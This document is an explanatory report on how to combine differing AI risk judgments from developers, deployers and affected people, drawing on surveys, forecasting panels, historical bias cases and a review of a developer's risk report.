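# Combining conflicting judgments of AI risk from developers, deployers and affected people

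## What do developers, deployers and affected people disagree about?

Aggregating risk judgments means combining several people's views about the dangers of something into one view that an organisation can act on. A risk judgment is a person's or group's view of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or whether it is acceptable. The company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the organisation that wants to use it and the people it will affect often reach different judgments, but there is only one decision to make about whether the system goes into use.

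In a hypothetical case, a hospital board is considering buying a triage model, software that ranks arriving emergency patients by urgency. The board asks three parties how likely the model is to contribute to a serious injury within a year. The developer says 1%, the hospital 5%, and a patient panel 20%. The board's risk threshold, the level above which it will not deploy a system, is 6%. Two common formulas for combining the answers give results on opposite sides of that threshold. Before choosing a formula, the board should ask why the answers differ so much.

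### Three roles, often held together

A developer builds an AI model or system. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider", which, as the European Commission's *Article 3* shows, also covers a body that has someone else build the system and then markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, bank or public office, that puts an AI system to use. Affected people are a system's users and anyone else whose life it affects, whether or not they chose to use it.

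Affected people are the least clearly defined of the three groups. The EU AI Act's list of 68 definitions mentions affected persons in its entry on AI literacy but doesn't define them. MIT's catalogue of the parties around AI limits *Affected Stakeholder* to those "indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs" and gives users a separate entry. For a triage model, a wider definition that includes users is more useful, because the nurse who reads the score and the patient who waits because of it may each notice problems that the other misses.

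A person or organisation may hold several roles. Under Recital 83 of the AI Act, a company that acts in more than one role at the same time has to meet the obligations of each. A hospital that writes its own triage model and uses it in its emergency department is both developer and deployer, and its nurses may also be affected people if they later become patients there. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) instead classifies people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide about it. He calls these roles "distinct but compatible" and has the analyst look for combinations that raise ethical problems. An obvious candidate would be someone who bears the risk but neither benefits from it nor decides about it.

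People in the same role also disagree with each other. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Petrica, Marza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 medical and technical professionals and grouped them by their attitude to AI. The cautious group had 20 medical people and 19 others, and the enthusiastic group was almost as mixed. Among the enthusiasts, however, those with medical training expected much less of AI in triage itself than those with technical training did. Respondents recruited one another and 61 of them were still students, so the proportions can't be generalised to hospital staff. Still, a single risk estimate from a hospital, such as 5%, probably hides a good deal of disagreement among its staff.

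### Likelihood, severity and what is acceptable

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses much the same definition in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its voluntary guidance on managing AI risk. It treats risk tolerance, an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives, as a separate matter and does not prescribe a level. A full risk judgment therefore has three parts: how likely the harm is, how severe it is, and how much risk is acceptable.

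Two parties can agree on any one of the likelihood of an injury, the kind of injury they mean, and the acceptable level of risk, and still disagree about deployment. Suppose the developer and the patient panel mean the same injury and both accept the board's 6% limit, but the developer estimates the likelihood at 1% and the panel at 20%. The developer would deploy and the panel would not. In a second case, they agree that the likelihood is 5%, but the developer is thinking of a broken wrist that is treated too late and the panel of a missed stroke, for which it considers a 6% limit far too lenient. In a third, they agree on the 5% and on the stroke, but the panel will not accept a risk above 2%. More data about the model would help with the first disagreement but not the third.

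In ordinary talk, people often don't separate the different meanings of "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings, including the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. A developer who calls the risk low may mean its probability, while a patient who calls it high may mean how bad the harm would be, in which case their statements don't contradict each other.

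Multiplying probability by severity gives the expectation value, which many disciplines use as their standard measure of risk. It combines two parts of the judgment into one number and leaves out the third. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must pick the second. A person who particularly wants to avoid large disasters may pick the first without making any error about the numbers.

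Pessimism is different from cautiousness. The encyclopedia defines a pessimist as someone who gives bad outcomes a higher probability than the most plausible estimate would, and a cautious person as someone who tries to keep the worst outcomes improbable, even if that lowers the expected benefit. The panel's 20% may be pessimistic, or the developer's 1% may be optimistic, but nobody can tell without some idea of the most plausible figure. A patient who accepts the developer's 1% and still refuses is being cautious, and better evidence for the 1% need not change her mind.

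### Where the differences come from

Some of the gap between 1% and 20% may arise because the groups have different information. NIST notes that developers often do not know how customers will use their systems, and deployers may not recognise that their own use brings different risks from those the developer considered. Laboratory measurements can also differ from what happens in operation. The triage model's developer knows its error rate on old records, the hospital knows how few staff it has on the night shift, and patients know how long someone can sit in the waiting room before anyone checks on them again.

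People may also disagree because they interpret the wording of the question differently, such as what it means for a model to "contribute" to an injury. Triage nurses already overlook urgent cases at peak hours, as Petrica and colleagues point out, so a developer might count only injuries beyond those that would have happened anyway, while a patient might count every injury in which the model had a part. Both readings are reasonable, and they can produce very different percentages from the same events.

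People also disagree about which harms to count. For *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 patients, eight health professionals and about as many developers about a tool that predicts a pregnant patient's risk of depression after birth. All the groups wanted to limit harm. Patients worried most about stigma and consequences outside medicine, including a visit from child protection services. Health professionals were most concerned about bias in the model, and developers focused on catching problems during development. The interviews are too few to show how common each worry is, and the researchers had built the tool themselves. But the interviews do show how a developer's list could omit a harm that matters greatly to patients. A guide to risk controversies from the National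 Academies goes further and describes laypeople and experts as solving different problems.

Parties who share the same data and the same definition may still hold different causal models, or beliefs about how one thing leads to another. A wrong score causes an injury only if a nurse follows it and nobody catches the mistake in time. Suppose everyone expects the model to rank 20 patients a year dangerously low. If each such error has a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in a serious injury, independently of the others, the chance of at least one injury in the year is about 1%. If the chance per error is 1 in 90, the yearly figure is about 20%. The entire disagreement between the developer and the patient panel could come from how much each trusts a busy nurse to overrule the score.

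The parties rely on their values when they weigh one outcome against another. A model might shorten the average wait but do worse for patients who describe their pain poorly. A trial can measure both effects but not settle whether the trade is worthwhile.

Exposure to harm also matters, because the people who gain from a system may not be the ones its failures hurt. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous responses. The experts judged users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These findings are expert opinion,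 not data on actual injuries, but they give a reason to expect that people who agree on the probability of harm will set different thresholds for acceptable risk.

### What the public arguments turn on

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure how much each source of disagreement contributes to one body of public debate about AI risk. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives, from its start in April 2018 to episode 493 in March 2026. They extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from the guests' remarks, along with the premises behind each one, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and evaluations. An earlier version of the paper used four types: definitional, factual, causal and moral.

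Two language models extracted the arguments separately, and a third compared the results and made the final choice. The models also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unsaid. This matters because 42.5% of the evaluations were unspoken. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but their check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements.

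Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on three topics: existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity), jobs, and human relationships. When the two conclusions were inconsistent, the models searched for the premises that clashed and marked as "roots" the clashes that did not depend on any other. If disagreement were spread evenly across all premises, each type of premise would have the same share of the roots as it has of the premises. The table gives this expected share in brackets after the share the study found.

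| Topic | Facts | Forecasts | Causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 19.0% (38.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 40.1% (28.6%) |
| Jobs | 7.5% (33.8%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 37.8% (29.0%) |
| Human relationships | 6.9% (34.2%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |

The speakers disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. Evaluations accounted for fewer disagreements than expected on existential risk and jobs. On relationships, they accounted for about a third of disagreements, somewhat more than expected, but that debate was small and the excess could be chance. The two sides of the relationships debate were often making claims about different things, and only about a quarter of the opposed pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk.

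Two people can agree on one part of a risk judgment and disagree on another. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether its failures would be recoverable. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argues that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is the right benefit to measure, though he does not dispute her measurements. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about who will share in the gains and what society owes to those who lose out.

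Values may stay hidden in conversation. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unspoken premises, and that a separate project in which opposing experts argued for months also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal beliefs. For a hospital board, the choice of speakers is a bigger limitation. The podcast guests are mostly experts or close to it, they speak about AI in general, and hardly any speak as patients whose place in the queue depends on a score. Values and exposure could easily explain more of the disagreement among patients than they did on the podcast.

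The source of a disagreement affects what can be done about it. Evidence can narrow a gap in forecasts or causal beliefs, whereas a clash of definitions or values calls for translation or negotiation. The hospital board can combine several judgments into one in three broad ways. A formula computes a single figure, such as the average, from the stated probabilities without changing them. In a discussion, the parties exchange information and reasons, and may revise their answers or settle on a common one. In a vote, each party chooses between options, such as deploying the model or not, and a rule turns the choices into a decision.

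## How far apart are their judgments?

Researchers have compared AI experts with the general public more often than they have compared developers with deployers and affected people. The public is much more pessimistic than experts about AI's overall effect on society, but gave a lower probability than experts did for a deadly or very costly AI accident. Experts also disagree widely with each other, and some people who are very worried about AI work for its developers.

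### Experts and the public

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the US. The team, from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, ran both surveys in the second half of 2024. The adults came from a standing Pew panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and Pew weighted their answers to match the population. To find experts, the team listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pew didn't weight the experts' answers because nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the expert population, so the results describe only the experts who replied. Conference authors are also a rough stand-in for developers, since many of them work at universities.

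Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap was wider for personal effects, with 76% of the experts and 24% of the public thinking AI was more likely to benefit than harm them. Among the public, 43% expected personal harm and a third were unsure.

One chapter of their report, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), breaks these worries down by topic. The table gives the share of each group that was "extremely" or "very" concerned.

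| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |

The two groups differ on jobs and relationships but agree on bias and inaccurate information. A triage model's most likely faults are wrong scores and scores that are less accurate for some kinds of patient. These resemble the two risks the groups agree on, which is mildly encouraging for the hospital board, although people who worry equally about AI in general could still disagree about a particular system.

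Although experts were more relaxed overall, 62% of them expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 33% of the public. In both groups, more than half worried that the US government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. Experts had more faith in AI's performance at some tasks. For example, 51% thought it would do better than people at driving passengers, compared with 19% of the public. Of the tasks Pew asked about, the public rated AI highest on medical diagnosis, but only 26% expected it to outperform the professionals.

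The public's concern has lasted. Pew Research Center surveyed another 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned (Faverio and Kikuchi, *ICYMI*, 2026). In 2024, the figures were 51% and 11%. In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), 64% of US adults, including majorities in both main parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly.

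A smaller and mostly European survey found a similar divide. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) collected 336 responses in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a survey-exchange site. After filtering, they had 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. Among the public, 83% considered AI's present impact on society negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. For the longer term, such as the next ten years, the figures were 77% and 51%, so practitioners were slightly more negative about the future than about the present.

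The views of practitioners and the public overlap a good deal. Based on the rank statistics that Loakman and Lin report, a randomly chosen practitioner views AI's present impact more favourably than a randomly chosen member of the public about 71% of the time, counting a tie as half. For long-term impact, the figure is about 66%. Both figures would be 50% if role made no difference. Knowing someone's role therefore helps predict their view, but a board that assumed every developer was more optimistic than every patient would often be wrong.

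They also asked whether companies should be able to train AI models on publicly available data without explicit consent. Majorities of both groups were opposed, but 31% of practitioners said yes, compared with only 4% of the public.

### When the question is a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, asks its members for numerical forecasts about AI every month. Its first waves included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also has about 60 superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were highly accurate, and about 1,400 members of the public.

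In May and June 2026, panellists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The public's estimate was little more than half the experts', although the public had been far more concerned about AI than experts in Pew's survey.

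The public also expected slower progress. A month earlier, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. A person can, without contradiction, expect AI to advance slowly and cause few large disasters but make everyday life worse.

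In the same wave, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, but only 50.9% of superforecasters did. Pew had found the public 20 percentage points more concerned than experts about AI reducing human connection. Experts and the public may therefore agree on what will happen to relationships but disagree about how much it matters. This is only a possibility, because the two surveys had different respondents and question wording, but it matches the distinction between the likelihood of a harm and its severity.

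Expectations about progress also affect how experts estimate the largest risks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-linked global catastrophe that would kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. It described a slow future, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow future, and at 5% and 10% in the rapid one. Two experts who agree about how dangerous a given level of AI would be could therefore report overall risks that differ severalfold because they disagree about how soon that level will arrive.

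The next wave, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 500,000 if it progressed rapidly. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but by a smaller margin. The groups mostly agreed that even rapid progress would change life satisfaction little. The public's lower estimate of disasters therefore did not come with greater optimism about the health benefits of rapid AI progress.

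### Disagreement among experts

A panellist's profession was a poor guide to their forecasts in LEAP's first three waves. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, such as economists and industry staff, on questions about AI progress. It found 32 statistically significant differences at the 5% level, compared with the roughly 20 that chance alone would produce. Industry staff did not systematically expect faster progress than the economists, computer scientists or policy researchers.

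Individual experts, however, disagreed substantially. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The variation would be entirely uncertainty if every expert gave the same broad range, and entirely disagreement if each were certain of a different figure. With an even split, the choice of expert can matter about as much as a single expert's stated uncertainty.

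The spread among experts can be larger than the gap between experts and the public. LEAP asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median expert said 25% and the public 15%, but a quarter of experts said around 50% or more, and another quarter said around 10% or less. A hospital that asked only one expert could mistake that person's view for the profession's.

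Profession seemed to matter more for questions about danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", the average was 1.57 among AI safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Safety researchers also firmly rejected the idea that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, averaging 1.29, while academics (2.93) and industry respondents (2.71) were close to the middle of the scale.

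These averages come from very few people. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and only 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he had recruited through a single AI safety fellowship. The safety researchers' nine averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated the statements. The gaps are large, but another seven might give noticeably different figures.

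Industry respondents in the survey disagreed more strongly than safety researchers did with the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Their average score was 1.86, against 2.14 for the safety researchers. Across all groups, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

In Pew's survey, McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI. Experts also differed by gender, with 63% of men but only 36% of women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US. A survey of developers that reached mostly men could therefore show more optimism than one that reached men and women equally, even if both sampled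 the same companies.

More than 1,100 AI company employees have also raised concerns publicly by signing the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signers are self-selected, and some colleagues who share their concern may prefer not to sign, so we can't infer from the number of signatures what share of the workforce is worried. But the letter does show that a company's official estimate can't be treated as the view of everyone who builds its systems.

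In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of human extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. He was more pessimistic than LEAP's median expert, who gave 10% for a less extreme catastrophe over the rest of the century, assuming rapid progress. Yet Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. A developer's employee can be alarmed about the systems of the next few years but comfortable with one on sale today, so the board needs to ask about the triage model itself.

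### The missing deployers

None of these surveys treats deployers as a separate group. Pew compared experts with the public, and Loakman and Lin compared practitioners with the public. LEAP sorts its experts by field, and Field sorted his experts by the kind of AI work they do. A hospital manager or a bank's head of lending would usually count as a member of the public.

In health care, the studies that include people from deploying organisations are small. Petrica and colleagues had no patient group, and Benda and colleagues interviewed patients but did not ask for probabilities. Neither study can show whether a typical hospital's estimate would fall between the developer's and the patients', as the 5% does in the triage example. There seems to be even less evidence on managers in banks and public offices.

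Sometimes staff start using a system before anyone in their organisation has formally judged it. Among Loakman and Lin's respondents who used AI tools at work, 43% of the public and 55% of the practitioners did so without their employer requiring or recommending it. Some of those employers may have known and not objected. Others may not have realised they were deployers, and so would have had no risk estimate to contribute.

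### Why the size of the gap is uncertain

Three of the surveys asked whether AI's future impact would be positive. The table shows the share of each group that said yes.

| Survey | Impact on | Experts or practitioners | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | The US, next 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | Society, long term | 33% | 10% | 23 |
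| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The US, next 20 years | 57.5% | 42.0% | 15.5 |

Pew and the institute asked nearly the same question and got nearly the same answer from experts, but the public's figure was 17% in Pew's survey and 42% in the institute's. Opinion may have changed in the two years between the surveys, although the AP-NORC poll gives little sign that Americans had become comfortable with AI's progress. A more likely reason is that the samples differed. LEAP's public group consists largely of people who were especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute reweighted their answers to resemble the US population. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates, for example, but not for a shared interest in forecasting that affects how people think about technology.

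Self-selection also affects the other surveys. Loakman and Lin's participants could pass the questionnaire on to people they knew, and 30% of their public sample worked in technology outside AI. Those respondents did not differ significantly from the rest of the public sample, but people who had no interest in AI, or no time for a survey, may never have opened the link. Recruiting volunteers through a mailing list is also unlikely to reach many of the patients who arrive at an emergency department.

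People can also rate only the risks they know about. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 US participants scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Most were familiar with failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but participants often did not know about problems that begin earlier, such as in how a developer collects data. Eight AI experts helped classify the scenarios but did not rate the risks themselves, so the study cannot show whether experts would have been more worried. It does show that low public concern about a harm may simply mean that few people have heard of it.

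Attitudes are hard to convert into estimates. A patient who thinks a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a death and one who thinks the chance is 20% may both tick "very concerned", because even a 1% chance of a death is serious. In Pew's survey, 17% of the public expected a positive impact. That figure is the share of people who held this view, not the public's estimate of the chance of a good outcome, and each of them may have been nearly certain or barely persuaded.

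Readers can misunderstand what even a numerical forecast measures. LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert certain that progress would be moderate could still have expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute changed its wording after critics pointed out the difference.

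All of these surveys concern AI in general or events on a national or global scale. None recorded how likely a developer, a hospital and its patients thought it was that one particular model would injure someone within a year, so the board cannot use them to judge whether a spread from 1% to 20% is unusual.

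## Which of the differences are biases?

A group is biased if its judgments are repeatedly wrong in the same direction, or if they change with something that has no bearing on the truth, such as who pays the group's salaries. A gap between two groups, such as the developer's 1% and the patient panel's 20%, does not prove that either is biased.

Checking judgments against the truth takes many outcomes. Suppose the hospital buys the triage model and a year passes without a serious injury. The developer gave that result a 99% chance and the panel gave it 80%, so it supports the developer's estimate over the panel's by a factor of only about 1.2. An injury would support the panel's estimate by a factor of 20, though events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen. If a hundred hospitals used similar models and received the same two estimates, the developer would expect an injury at about one of them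 and the panel at about 20, so a year's count would probably show which estimate was closer.

Few AI systems have such a record, so researchers more often look for irrelevant influences. They might put the same question to people who have the same evidence but different employers, and see whether the answers differ. A difference suggests that something besides the evidence is affecting the answers, but it doesn't show whose answers are distorted. If company scientists put a risk at 1% and university scientists put it at 5%, the company scientists may be understating it or the university scientists overstating it. The company scientists may also have seen data that the others haven't, which could explain the difference without bias.

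Neither check works on the level of risk that people are willing to accept, because that is a matter of values.

### Developers and sponsors

People who want a particular conclusion tend to examine the evidence against it harder than the evidence for it, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. An engineer who hopes a model is safe may, without lying, search a failed test for a fault in the set-up but accept a passed test at once. A company can also be selective about which tests it runs and which results it publishes, so that everything it says is true but the overall picture is too favourable.

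A famous example comes from the US space shuttle program. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would lose the vehicle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at NASA, the US space agency, put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

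Estimates for the main engines alone varied just as widely. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought a failure rate of 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's engineers at its Marshall centre said 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than the engineers at NASA, their customer, but NASA's managers were even more optimistic.

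In this case the estimates could be compared with the record of earlier rocket flights. A NASA range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 of them, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been correct, and about 39% at the engineers' 1 in 100.

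Feynman gathered the engineers' opinions after the accident, when it was easy to be pessimistic, and they might have given lower estimates of the risk a year earlier. But hindsight can't explain the managers' optimism. A NASA document from February 1985, almost a year before the accident, argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

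Toxicologists with different employers can be compared more closely, because they share a training and can answer identical questions. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology and the public. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in a shorter account of the same survey also titled *Intuitive Toxicology*, report that 170 toxicologists replied and that those in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did. The industry scientists were also somewhat more confident than their colleagues that animal tests predict effects on people. But they tended to be less confident than their colleagues when a test was said to show that a chemical caused cancer, a reversal that motivated reasoning would produce.

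The difference between employers also appeared in two other countries. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, received replies from 312 British toxicologists and again found those in industry more favourable to chemicals than those in universities. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues also surveyed Canadian toxicologists for *Intuitive Toxicology II*, and the technical judgments of the 150 who replied were again associated with where they worked. Only about 21 of the Canadians (14%) worked in private industry, so the British result is stronger evidence.

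But doubts about animal cancer tests are not limited to industry. Of the Canadian toxicologists, 66% agreed that animals' reactions reliably predict those of humans, but only 51% agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans. In Britain, 86% thought that animal studies overestimate the danger because some of the cancers result from effects that occur only at high doses. Industry scientists may have had the same technical reason for their doubts. People who already think well of chemicals may also be more likely to take jobs at chemical companies, in which case their employer did not cause their opinion.

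Financial ties can be closer than a job in the same industry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on some drugs before it decides whether to approve them. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting for a drug were about 1.5 times as high for members whose only financial ties were to its sponsor, the company seeking approval, as for members without ties. They were about five times as high for members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone. If a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting in favour, these ratios correspond to chances of about 60% and 83%.

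Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not clearly lean either way. This makes sense if money affects votes, because they had interests on both sides. But a company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already admire its products, and we can't separate that from the effect of the fees using voting records.

A study's findings are also associated with who paid for it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturers' studies of drugs and devices with studies paid for by others. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. There was too little data on harms, which matter most to the hospital board, to show a difference in either direction.

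The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the pattern. The manufacturers' studies even did better on one of them, which was whether participants and staff were kept unaware of who received which treatment. A company can run a careful trial against a weak competitor or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also back only products that are likely to work, which would not be a bias. The hospital board should therefore ask the triage model's developer for a list of every test it ran, as well as about the quality of the tests it chose to show.

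### Anthropic's public and private estimates

In one recent case, outside reviewers saw both the public and the private version of an AI developer's risk judgment. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considered whether AI was speeding up the company's research. If it is, new models could arrive faster than people can test them or build safeguards. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

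METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

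On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains, the team would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The August statement concerned only the part of the speed-up that came from AI, so this estimate does not by itself refute it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.8 three months after the August statement.

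Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's publications, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact size of the speed-up was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on its observations of current ones.

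In a May review, METR (2026) had also criticised the company's February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but considered Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. The staff survey that Anthropic relied on was small, and the summary of its results had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

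These reviews cover one company and one kind of risk, so they can't show how often developers understate risks. They don't establish that self-interest caused this understatement, because people without Anthropic's interests had also expected too little acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

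Anthropic's report also raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a long gap in the company's safeguards, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. A company set on hiding bad news would have left these out.

But a shared underestimate can't explain why the public version sounded more certain than the private one. Someone may have dropped a qualification while shortening the text, or preferred the more reassuring wording. The hospital board faces the same difficulty with the developer's 1%, because it receives the figure the company is willing to state, which may differ from the one its engineers believe. Similarly, Feynman could not decide whether NASA's managers had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to outsiders or to themselves.

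Outside reviewers have interests too. METR took no payment from Anthropic but depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might reduce that access. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had the work checked by a colleague who did not have that conflict.

### Deployers

An organisation that has paid for a system has a motive to believe in it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether to fund an aircraft after a rival had begun to sell a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 85% chose to spend the last million dollars of its budget, but only 17% would spend a million dollars on it when the company had not started the project. In another experiment, people who had invested in a project gave it a better chance of success than people who had not, so past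 spending changed their forecasts as well as their choices. These decisions were imaginary, but a hospital that has spent a year installing a triage model may be open to the same error.

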